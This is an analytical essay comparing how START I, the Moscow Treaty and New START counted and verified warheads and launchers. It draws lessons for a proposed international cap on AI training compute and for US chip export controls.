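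A side could evade that second rule by building a missile for ten warheads and testing it with three. The negotiators therefore set a minimum warhead count for each missile, equal to 40% of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. For a missile with 1,100 kilograms of throw-weight and a 100-kilogram reentry vehicle, the result is 4.4, so it counted as at least four warheads. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet negotiators insisted on 40% because some of their designs were less efficient. If a missile went through the motions of releasing a warhead during a test but released nothing, that also counted as a warhead.

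The treaty had similar rules for launchers. A deployed launcher counted as loaded even if it was empty. A new silo started to count when the builders finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after they broke ground, whichever came first. These rules are crude, but they settle disputes in advance. A cap on chips "in use" would cause the same kind of dispute over chips in a warehouse.

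Both sides also wanted credit for removing warheads from existing missiles, which is called downloading. This again raised the worry of breakout, because a side could put the warheads back. As a compromise, each side could subtract up to 1,250 downloaded warheads from its count. The United States could download its Minuteman III missiles and two other types. It had 500 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, so cutting them all to one would have used up 1,000 of the 1,250. The Soviet Union had already cut its SS-N-18 submarine missiles from seven warheads to three, and the four removed from each missile counted against its allowance.

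Several smaller rules made reloading harder. ICBMs of the same type carrying different numbers of warheads could not share a base. In the bigger reductions, the owner had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a smaller one. Of the downloading rules, this one would have done the most to slow a breakout, but it relied on trust because the treaty never defined "platform", each side decided for itself what to destroy, and nobody checked.

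The treaty's counting rules were most generous for bombers. An American heavy bomber could carry up to 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles but counted as only ten warheads, and Soviet bombers were similarly undercounted. These rules covered a set number of bombers on each side, and each bomber beyond that number counted as many warheads as the cruise missiles its type could actually carry. Article III of the treaty sets the number at 150 for the United States and 180 for the Soviet Union, though some secondary accounts give 150 for both.

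| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers at the discounted rate | 150 | 180 |
| Warheads counted for each | 10 | 8 |
| Most cruise missiles allowed on each | 20 | 16 |
| Total counted | 1,500 | 1,440 |
| Most they could carry | 3,000 | 2,880 |

150 American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles and count as 1,500, while 180 Soviet bombers could carry 2,880 and count as 1,440. The two sides had different numbers of bombers, missiles per bomber and counted missiles per bomber, yet their totals of uncounted missiles differed by only 60. Neither 150 nor 180 is conspicuous in Schelling's sense. They look like numbers that negotiators adjusted until some total came out nearly equal.

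A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried, so each side could keep far more warheads than the 6,000 ceiling suggested. Reischauer estimated that the United States would have about 10,500 strategic warheads under the treaty, compared with 12,900 in early 1991 and 11,500 in the forces it was already planning. The discount was sensible because bombers are slow. But Krepon defended numerical limits on the grounds that outsiders can read them like a temperature gauge, and this one understated the estimated American total by more than 4,000 warheads. It also can't be compared directly with the later ceiling of 1,550, which counted warheads differently.

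### What the limits needed underneath them

The central limits covered only deployed weapons, so a side could have hidden extra weapons in other categories. Article IV addressed this with more than two dozen further limits. It allowed each side up to 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers, 45 test launchers (40 after seven years), 60 training launchers and 20 test bombers. Each side could put no more than 20 missiles on museum display after signing.

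Two of the secondary limits existed only to protect the inspections. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from warhead checks, so each side could have only two in dry dock near each base. Each side could also have at most 50 missile storage and repair sites. Neither had more than ten at the time, but inspectors had a fixed quota of visits, and without the limit a country could have spread its spare missiles over more sites than they could visit. A cap on AI chips in service would need similar limits for spares, test machines and chips in transit, and perhaps a limit on the number of sites an owner could declare.

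However, the treaty set no general limit on warheads in storage, and it did not cover sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles or the Soviet Backfire bomber. Separate political declarations by the two governments, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, allowed each side up to 880 deployed sea-launched cruise missiles and the Soviet Union up to 500 Backfires. Nobody inspected the cruise missile figures. The treaty's seven limits closed more gaps than one would have, but gaps remained where weapons were hardest to count or where one side refused to have them counted.

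Nine documents came attached to the articles, all of them legally part of the treaty:

- an annex of definitions and an annex of agreed statements
- a memorandum listing each side's weapons, with their numbers and locations
- protocols on inspections, notifications, throw-weight, telemetry, the conversion or destruction of weapons, and the joint commission that handled questions about compliance

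The treaty also came with four separate agreements, seven binding letters and 32 statements. Its definitions annex includes "air base" because the treaty had to distinguish the places where bombers are based from the factories, test centres and training schools where they might also be parked.

The throw-weight limit required several other numbers to define how throw-weight is measured. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight* takes three pages to set out the method. Because a missile can carry more over a short distance than a long one, the protocol fixes the distance for new types at 11,000 kilometres for ICBMs and 9,500 for submarine missiles. The calculation assumes a spherical Earth that doesn't rotate and a flight with no air resistance. The protocol also limits how much leftover fuel engineers may assume and rounds the result to the nearest 50 kilograms.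 If the two sides disagreed about a missile, the figure its owner had declared stood until they settled the matter.

Checking the figure depended on telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. An analyst can work out a missile's weight from its engine's thrust and its acceleration. The treaty therefore banned encryption and jamming during test flights and required each side to hand over tapes of the signals afterwards. An exception let each side hide the data from up to eleven flights a year. The limit takes one sentence in Article II, but it needed its own measuring protocol, a second protocol on telemetry, and access to some of the other side's most closely guarded test data.

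Both governments had to report frequently. Thomson counts 82 types of notification in one protocol and 22 more in another. Each side had to report a change in its declared weapons within five days, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol*, and the two exchanged a full set of updated data every six months.

Inspectors then checked the declarations on the ground, through twelve kinds of inspection. Each year, each side could do up to ten of the best-known kind, which counted the reentry vehicles on a missile, and up to fifteen to check the declared numbers at a site. A typical team had ten people and 24 hours, which could be extended by eight. The first round began in March 1995, when three American teams set out to inspect 71 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over 120 days. During the seven years of cuts, the United States carried out 335 inspections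 and Russia 243, or about 48 and 35 a year. New START later allowed each side 18 a year, although the START I figures include a burst of one-off checks at the beginning.

American inspectors also kept a permanent post at the Votkinsk missile plant for the treaty's full fifteen years to count the mobile missiles leaving it. Russia had the same right in Utah but could no longer use it from 2000, after the United States stopped making the missile monitored there.

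### What it cost, and the verdicts

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, said START I was 700 pages long while arguing for a much shorter treaty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rumsfeld and Russia*. He did not say which documents he was counting. The treaty's nineteen articles fill 21 pages in NTI's reprint, so if his figure is roughly right, nearly all of the length is in the attachments, where the two sides listed their weapons and set out procedures for inspecting each other. Rumsfeld thought such length was outdated. In testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he described his critics as people who would have preferred a "voluminous, legalistic arms control agreement".

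Reischauer expected START to save the United States a few hundred million dollars a year at most, and he warned that the cost of monitoring and compliance could cancel the savings, especially in the first years. His office had budgeted about $200 million a year for arms control compliance under the forces then planned. It estimated that a treaty with START's warhead totals and a ban on heavy missiles would add about $300 million, bringing the total to around 1% of the $50 billion a year that the country was spending on nuclear forces. These forecasts, in 1992 dollars, were made before any inspections under the treaty. The same work would also have been a heavier burden for Russia, which was short of money for most of the 1990s.

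Thomson made the best argument that START's detail would help later negotiators. He pointed out in 1992 that its verification procedures were general enough to check much deeper cuts, so negotiators wouldn't have to write them again. Bush and Boris Yeltsin had just agreed to go down to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads each, and they planned to use START's procedures to verify the cuts. The resulting treaty, START II, never came into force, so Thomson's idea was not tested in the way he expected.

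Nikolai Sokov, who worked on the START I negotiations as a Soviet diplomat and later became an arms control scholar in the United States, gave the most quoted verdict on the treaty. In *START I Treaty*, he judges that it proved "excessively complicated, cumbersome, and expensive to continue", and that this is why the United States and Russia replaced it. He also says that the limits on warheads and delivery vehicles quickly went out of date, while the verification and transparency provisions remained valuable until the treaty's last days.

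The Russian figures support his point about the limits. In December 2001, when the reductions were due, Russia declared 1,136 delivery vehicles, 464 under the ceiling. It declared 5,518 warheads, closer to the limit of 6,000, but both countries went on cutting after that. A sublimit stops mattering once a side has fewer weapons than it allows. A list of the other side's missiles and their locations is useful at any force level, and perhaps more useful at low ones, where a few hidden missiles matter more.

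A treaty that kept START I's inspections would also need much of its detail, though it could more easily do without the sublimits. An inspector confirming that a base has 46 missiles needs rules for whether a missile in a canister counts, how to treat an empty silo, and which buildings are part of the base.

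## The case for a few ceilings over detailed rules: the Moscow Treaty and New START

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, while American and Russian inspectors were still visiting each other's bases under START I. The treaty is about 500 words long. It required each country to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012 and let each decide how. Eight years later, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, which combined three ceilings with several hundred pages of rules. Only the Moscow Treaty was really simple, though New START also looks simple next to START I.

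### One limit, counted two ways

The Moscow Treaty's ceiling was a range, 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, rather than a single figure. In practice only the upper figure was a limit, since a country with 2,200 warheads complied. Bush had announced in November 2001 that the United States would cut to this range anyway, but Putin wanted a written agreement.

Woolf's 2016 report for the US Congress, *The New START Treaty*, explains that the Moscow Treaty had no definitions or counting rules, so each government decided for itself which warheads to count. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles plus the bombs and cruise missiles stored at its bomber bases. Russia left out bomber weapons because none of them were on a bomber.

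Both readings are reasonable, but they give very different totals. Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, estimated in March 2010 that Russia had about 2,600 deployed strategic warheads, including those for its bombers. By the American method, Russia still had to cut about 400 of them by the end of 2012. Without the bomber weapons, his figures put Russia below 1,740, near the bottom of the treaty's range, so it had already made the required cuts.

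The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, and each country had to declare its total only once, on the day of the deadline. Both governments relied on START I, which still gave them lists of each other's missiles, bombers and bases. This saved a lot of work, but START I was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow deadline. START I inspectors also checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type, while the Moscow Treaty limited the warheads actually deployed. For fourteen months after START I expired, the Moscow Treaty was in force without it, and neither side had any right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

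Arms control groups in Washington had objected to most of this in 2002. They pointed out that the treaty would expire on the same day its limit took effect, so a country could legally go back above 2,200 the next day. Neither side had to destroy any warheads, and either could store them instead. Neither country had to make the one declaration, because New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, almost two years before the deadline.

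The treaty seems to deserve little credit for the cuts that did happen. By 2010 the United States had about 2,100 deployed warheads, within the treaty's range, but Bush had promised that before there was a treaty. Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, a commentary by a former Bush administration official, argues that arms treaties generally work this way and mostly record cuts that governments have already decided to accept. The Moscow Treaty was close to a tacit agreement put in writing, but it didn't meet Schelling's standard for one, which was that each side should be able to recognise the limit the other was keeping to. The two sides had the same numerical limit but counted warheads toward it differently.

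### Why New START had three ceilings

In July 2009 Obama and Medvedev agreed that their treaty would have two limits. The U.S. Department of Defense gives the starting ranges as 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads. According to Isaacs and Reif (2010), in *Analysis of the “New START” Treaty*, Russia preferred to count delivery vehicles and the United States preferred to count deployed warheads, and the treaty largely split the difference. So for each country, at least one of the ceilings was there partly because the other wanted it.

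The negotiators added a third ceiling during the talks.

| Ceiling | What it covered | How the treaty counted it |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | One each |
| 1,550 | Warheads on those missiles and bombers | The actual number on each missile, and one for each bomber |
| 800 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | One each, loaded or empty |

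New START's ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, was there to limit empty launchers. The treaty counted a launcher as "deployed" only if it had a missile in it, so a country could get under the limit of 700 by lifting missiles out of their silos and could put them back later. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives this kind of breakout as the reason for the extra limit. It was a real possibility, because the United States already had 100 empty silos. A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could keep at most 100 more launchers or bombers in reserve, but one that deployed fewer could keep more. Russia, which had proposed a limit of 500 delivery vehicles, could have deployed 500 and kept another 300 launchers empty.

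The extra ceiling probably took very little extra work to verify. Anyone checking the limit of 700 already had to know which launchers were loaded, and therefore which were empty. The treaty didn't limit spare missiles, but it required each side to keep them at listed sites, and a spare missile isn't much use without a launcher.

### What the negotiators dropped

New START had none of START I's four sublimits and no cap on throw-weight. Its Article II let each side choose its own mix of weapons, which negotiators call freedom to mix.

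The reasons mostly have to do with how Russia had changed. Pifer (2010), a retired American diplomat, explains in *New START* that after the Cold War neither government felt it needed a say in the shape of the other's force. The heavy SS-18 missiles that START I had cut in half were getting old, and the factory that built them was now in Ukraine. Russia had also not built the hundreds of mobile missiles that Washington once feared. According to Woolf, it was building fewer than ten new missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. She adds that Russia wanted to drop the old rules on mobile missiles because they burdened only Russia, and that American officials now agreed that such missiles could be good for stability.

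These were good reasons in 2010, but they show only that the danger had faded, not that sublimits are a bad idea. Pifer expected Russia to give up heavy missiles altogether. Instead it developed a new one, the Sarmat, which it first flew successfully in April 2022. New START would have counted the Sarmat's launchers and warheads under its general ceilings, but it did not limit how much of Russia's force could consist of heavy missiles.

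Dropping the throw-weight cap also made verification easier. START I's negotiators had needed telemetry from test flights to check throw-weight and to tell new types of missile from old ones. New START had no rules on either, so compliance could be checked without telemetry. Russia was glad to stop sharing it because, as Pifer explains, Russia was testing two new missiles while the United States was testing only familiar ones, so the Americans stood to learn more from the exchange. The two sides still agreed to share data from up to five launches a year because some US senators cared about it.

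The most important change was to how the two sides counted missile warheads. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and by 2009 its totals were far too high. Pifer reports that START I credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads that July, when it had deployed about 2,200, and Russia with almost 3,900, when analysts thought it had 2,600 or 2,700. Some of the American excess came from four submarines that the navy had converted to carry conventional cruise missiles. START I still counted each submarine as having 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, which added 768 warheads that the submarines no longer carried.

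New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. This was more accurate, and it suited the US Navy, which put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type. But inspectors could no longer count launchers and multiply by a fixed number of warheads, because each missile had its own count, which the owner could change.

The inspections worked by sampling. The visiting team received a list of how many warheads were on each missile at the base, then picked one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, which the host could cover as long as they could still be counted. If one missile in ten carried undeclared warheads, a single visit would have a 10% chance of finding a violation. Ten visits in a year would have about a 65% chance, and three years of visits about 96%. A government could hide a small amount of cheating for a while, but it would run a large risk of being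 caught for the sake of a few extra warheads.

### What they kept

New START kept many of START I's procedures. The two countries exchanged a full database of their weapons every six months and notified each other when they moved weapons or changed their status. They also kept a joint commission for compliance questions, renamed the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year.

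New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but Woolf regards the two totals as essentially equivalent because each visit to an operating base under New START did two jobs that START I had split between separate visits. Counting those ten visits twice brings the New START total to 28.

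New START was stricter than START I in one respect. It recorded serial numbers for every long-range missile and heavy bomber it covered, while START I recorded them only for mobile missiles. Inspectors could read the numbers and check them against the database. A missile in the wrong place would be a violation even if the totals were right.

But American inspectors lost their permanent post at the Votkinsk missile factory, which the Bush administration had already agreed to give up. The rules for scrapping weapons also became much looser. Under START I, a country had to blow up a silo or dig it out to a depth of several metres. New START also allowed it to fill the silo with rubble or gravel, or to use a method of its own, which the other side could ask to see but couldn't reject. The looser rules saved money but later led to a dispute over converted launchers.

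### How simple was it?

Shortly before New START was signed, Isaacs and Reif passed on reports that the treaty would be about 20 pages long, with another 150 for its protocol and annexes, though the annexes weren't finished yet. In the official print, the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the treaty takes up 17 pages, and the protocol and its three annexes take up 339. All 356 pages are legally binding. Each page holds only a couple of hundred words, so the whole text is probably around 70,000 words, about 140 times as long as the Moscow Treaty.

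New START's three ceilings fill less than a page, and its counting rules fill more than four. The protocol defines over 80 terms, including "airplane" and "each year". Inspections had an annual quota, so the two sides had to agree on when the year started.

New START's annex on telemetry runs to 15 pages, almost as long as the treaty itself. It sets out how quickly a country must deliver spare parts for the machines that play back the other side's recordings, and who pays for trainees' meals. None of the three ceilings depends on any of this. Some of the pages are there for political reasons, so length is a poor measure of how much verification a limit needs.

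New START was simpler than START I. It had three central limits instead of seven, and it dropped most of the two dozen secondary limits, including those on spares and test launchers. It kept a few, such as a limit of ten test bombers. Each side also had far more freedom to choose its forces and decide how to scrap them. But New START was not clearly a simple agreement, because checking whether Russia was complying still required definitions, a database, inspectors and a forum for raising complaints.

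Leaving out definitions also had risks. New START defined a mobile launcher as something mounted on a "self-propelled device", which fits a truck but not a railway car, since a railway car needs a locomotive. Russia had retired its last rail-based missiles, so the negotiators hadn't written a definition for them. Within three weeks of the signing, a critic was asking whether Russia could put missiles on trains without counting them. Woolf thinks the treaty's broader definition of a launcher would have covered them anyway, and that the commission could have settled the details. That seems right, but the commission would then have had to supply what the treaty left out.

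### One force under both treaties

The counting rules matter more than the number of ceilings, as a hypothetical force shows. Suppose a country has 100 missiles of a type it has tested with eight warheads each, but has loaded only four on each. It also has 20 bombers that can each carry 20 long-range cruise missiles. The bombers are American, so each counts as ten warheads under START I. The table also gives the Moscow Treaty count by each side's method, assuming the country stores a full set of cruise missiles at its bomber bases.

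| | START I | Moscow Treaty, US method | Moscow Treaty, Russian method | New START | Weapons it actually has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles | 800 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 20 bombers | 200 | 400 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Total warheads | 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 420 | 800 |

START I's total is 200 too high and New START's is 380 too low. A journalist who saw the count fall from 1,000 to 420 would conclude that the country had cut its warheads by more than half, when it hadn't removed any.

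START I's total is closer to the actual number than its separate counts suggest, but only because its errors partly cancel out. It overcounts missile warheads by 400 and undercounts bomber weapons by 200. New START counts the missile warheads exactly but leaves out nearly all of the bomber weapons.

The two rules also give different results when the country changes its forces. Suppose it puts four more warheads on every missile. The START I total stays at 1,000, because that treaty already counted every missile as full, while New START's total rises to 820, because it counts the warheads actually on the missiles. A country can also get under a New START ceiling by taking warheads off its missiles and storing them. START I gave only limited credit for that and otherwise required the country to eliminate launchers.

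A compute cap would face a similar choice. Counting every chip at its maker's rated speed would be like START I's rule. It would be easy to check but would overstate what idle or badly connected chips can do. Counting the computing that chips actually do would be closer to New START's rule, but someone would have to check how the owner was using them.

### The bomber rule and the size of the cuts

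Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting the actual load would have given zero. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* presents one warhead per bomber as a compromise between counting zero and accounting for the weapons stored nearby. It adds that bombers are too slow for a surprise attack, so undercounting their weapons does no harm. Woolf calls the number arbitrary, and Pifer, who supported the treaty, more or less agrees.

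The official explanation justifies a discount, but not such a big one. Kristensen asked why the negotiators hadn't picked ten, as in START I, or twelve, his figure for the mid-range capacity of the two countries' bombers. He reported, citing unnamed American officials, that the United States had wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but Russia refused because it didn't want inspectors in the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. This explains the number better than the official explanation does. If the officials are right, the two governments accepted a less accurate count in return for less intrusive inspections.

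Kristensen estimated that the rule left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. That total was larger than the combined arsenals of Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan at the time.

The White House said that the new limit was 30% below the Moscow Treaty's, and news reports rounded this up to a third. Critics from different camps thought this was misleading. Ford pointed out that the 30% is measured from 2,200, the top of the old range, and that the cut is 8.8% when measured from 1,700, the bottom. He also calculated that the 60 nuclear bombers the United States then had could carry 1,136 weapons but would count as 60. If all of them were full and the remaining 1,490 places under the ceiling went to missile warheads, the United States could have had 2,626 warheads ready for use without breaking the new treaty. That is more than the Moscow Treaty's upper limit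 by the American way of counting. This is an extreme case that nobody was planning, and Kristensen's figures imply that the United States had only around 500 weapons at its bomber bases.

*An Independent Assessment of New START*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the same complaint about the bomber rule and added that the new treaty had dropped START I's cap on how many cruise missiles each bomber could carry. It contrasted New START with the Moscow Treaty, which it described as counting all the warheads at bomber bases, but only the United States had counted that way. Russia had counted no bomber warheads under the Moscow Treaty, so by its method New START, which counted one per bomber, was slightly stricter.

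New START's bomber rule mattered more because the treaty had no sublimits. START I had also undercounted bomber weapons, but its sublimit on missile warheads limited how many a side could add in the places it saved on bombers. New START undercounted bomber weapons further and removed the sublimit. As Kristensen noted, a country could then use the saved places for warheads on fast missiles, the weapons that START I's negotiators had worried about most.

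Ford wasn't much bothered by any of this. He thought Obama was right not to worry about bombers, and he cared more about openness between the two countries than about totals. He objected to how the White House was selling the treaty. Kristensen supported ratifying it and described it as more of a verification treaty than a reductions treaty. Pifer also gave the transparency a lot of weight. All three seem to have valued the rules and inspections at least as much as the headline numbers. Most people still heard about the numbers, though, and because each treaty had counted differently, a reader couldn't tell from 6,000, 2,200 and 1,550 how much the arsenals had shrunk.

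## What a single limit on AI compute leaves open

The most detailed public draft of a compute agreement also combines a simple numerical limit with many other rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. It sets out what a single cap would need in more detail than the 2023 proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

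A thousand H100s running at half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, at a cost of around a million dollars. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly 420 billion operations per token, so the developer would reach the limit after about 2.4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, used four or five times the limit. The largest training runs of that year used around 500 times the limit, so the limit would stop companies from repeating training runs they had already done.

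The draft has two more thresholds. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement, which the draft calls post-training, would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, which is close to a sublimit in treaty terms. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Nobody can recall those models, but large changes to them would still take a lot of chips.

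### Why the drafters chose FLOP

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that an agreement would ideally limit what AI systems can do. But it explains that developers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, which may be too late. They can calculate the training FLOP before they start, so they are also unlikely to exceed a FLOP limit by accident.

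MIRI gives other reasons, adapted from *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Training runs that use more FLOP also cost more, so a threshold mostly affects organisations with a lot of money. Outsiders can check the FLOP count from the chips and time a developer used, without seeing the model.

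Scher and colleagues also give a legal reason for using a number. They argue that it prevents disputes over how each side interprets a word like "dangerous", and they cite the 1974 US-Soviet treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That seems right about "dangerous", but a limit in FLOP still requires definitions of FLOP and of everything else that inspectors would use to enforce it.

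### The definitions under the number

Developers can train with 8-bit numbers, which take about half the work of 16-bit ones. If an agreement counted each 8-bit operation as half, a developer could do twice as many within the limit. The MIRI draft instead counts whichever is higher, the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent. A run of 10²⁴ operations counts as 10²⁴ with 8-bit numbers and 2 × 10²⁴ with 32-bit numbers, so a developer can't lower the count by using numbers shorter than 16 bits.

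Nobody can watch every computer in the world for illegal training runs, so the draft also says which ones inspectors should watch. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Any such cluster would have to be in a facility that the owner's government had declared. The threshold is 253,440 in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length.

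The drafters set the limit at 16 H100s to fit the training thresholds. On their assumptions, that many chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years, so a small unmonitored cluster could do a little training but could hardly break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which keeps nearly all hobbyists below the limit. *Article II*, a version of the definitions on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is twice the limit that the book called clearly safe. The drafters say they might have to lower the limit to eight.

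The draft also needs a rule for which chips belong together. Without one, an owner of 1,600 chips could put 16 in each of 100 buildings and declare none of them. So chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has linked them to work on the same job. Homes and small offices rarely have connections that fast, while data centres use much faster ones. The draft therefore includes a threshold for interconnect bandwidth, but only to decide which chips to add together.

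American officials faced the same question in November 2026, when they restricted the computing power that Chinese customers can rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suppliers need a licence for chips bound for a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 757 H100s. The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work as a single whole.

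This American definition has no figure for bandwidth. Inspectors can measure a connection against the MIRI figure of 25 gigabits, but owners can also see from it exactly how fast a connection can be without counting. The American wording covers more arrangements but leaves more room for dispute. Morrison Foerster has told its clients to consider sending the government comments on several points, including the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

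### Chips built to fit the rules

US export controls provide the best evidence that companies will design chips to get around a limit on speed. These rules limit what each chip can do, while a treaty would probably cap a country's total compute, but the opportunity for substitution is similar.

In October 2022, the US government began to require licences for advanced AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence if it passed two thresholds, a TPP of 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 was well over both. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100 but a slower interconnect.

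| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | 900 |

The interconnect test made the rule weaker because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both thresholds. A rule with only the speed test would have covered the H800. Extra parameters close gaps only if exceeding any one of the limits is enough to require a licence.

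The slower interconnect was still a handicap. Interconnect figures count traffic in both directions, so an H800 can send 200 gigabytes a second and an H100 can send 450. If each chip had to send 140 gigabytes after every second of arithmetic, each step would take about 1.7 seconds on H800s and 1.3 on H100s. Engineers can recover much of the lost time. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. Nobody outside the company can say how much better V3 would have been if trained on H100s, but it was close to the best models of its time.

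*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, revised the 2022 rules. It dropped the interconnect test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the H800. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because buyers could otherwise have replaced one large chip with several small ones.

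Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just short of both tests in the revised rules. Chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more now needed a licence or a special exemption if their density was at least 1.6, and the H20's TPP was 2,368. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed one if their density was at least 3.2, and the H20's density was about 2.9. Such narrow misses on both tests are hard to explain as a coincidence. The revised rules had no threshold for memory bandwidth, and the H20's was 19% higher than the H100's.

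The H20 has only 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP), so it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100 in arithmetic. That makes the H20 a poor chip for training large models. But memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can answer a single user, and with a 70-gigabyte model an H20 could generate up to 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. A buyer who wanted to run models for the public could reasonably prefer the H20.

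In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell, before Washington began granting licences that summer. The rules then gained a parameter for memory bandwidth, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls total DRAM bandwidth. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and otherwise presume they will refuse.

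This time a chip has to stay under limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth, so exceeding either one is enough to exclude it. But the limits are high enough that the H20 passes easily, as does the H200, which has about seven times the H20's TPP. The rule also gives AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip that qualifies, though it only just does, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. By the time the government limited memory bandwidth, it no longer wanted to keep out the H20, the chip that had exposed the lack of such a limit.

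The bureau also requires exporters to report each chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use, which it does not limit. A laboratory in the United States has to test samples. If Nvidia or AMD offered a chip that did unusually well on one of these measures, officials would at least have the figure.

### The same gap under a cap on totals

Export rules allow a chip that falls below a performance threshold, however many a buyer orders, although the 2026 rule also limits each product's sales to China to half of its US sales. Under a treaty cap on total computing power, every chip would use up part of the allowance, though some would use up less than they should.

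Suppose a job must move one byte to or from memory for every 100 operations. Chip A can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and chip B can do 400 trillion. Both can move 4 terabytes a second, which is enough for 400 trillion operations a second. So chip A spends 60% of its time waiting for data, and both chips run the job at 400 trillion operations a second.

If a treaty capped the total rated speed of each country's chips at one million trillion operations a second, a country could own 1,000 of chip A or 2,500 of chip B.

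| Fleet | Rated speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | Work delivered (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of chip A | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 2,500 of chip B | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 of chip B | 400,000 | 4,000 | 400,000 |

Both countries in the first two rows comply with the cap, yet the one with chip B does 2.5 times as much work. Adding a second cap of 4,000 terabytes per second removes the gap, because the country with chip B can then own only 1,000 of those chips, and both countries deliver 400,000 trillion operations per second.

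The same reasoning works for any pair of caps. If C is the cap on operations per second, M is the cap on memory bandwidth, and a job needs r bytes per operation, then no fleet can do more than

work = the smaller of C and M ÷ r

In the example, M ÷ r is 4,000 terabytes divided by one hundredth of a byte, or 400,000 trillion operations. The two caps allow the same amount of arithmetic when a job needs M ÷ C, or one byte for every 250 operations. The memory cap limits jobs that need more memory traffic per operation than that, and the arithmetic cap limits jobs that need less. With the arithmetic cap alone, the maximum is C for every job, because a country can choose chips with enough memory bandwidth that its arithmetic units never wait for data.

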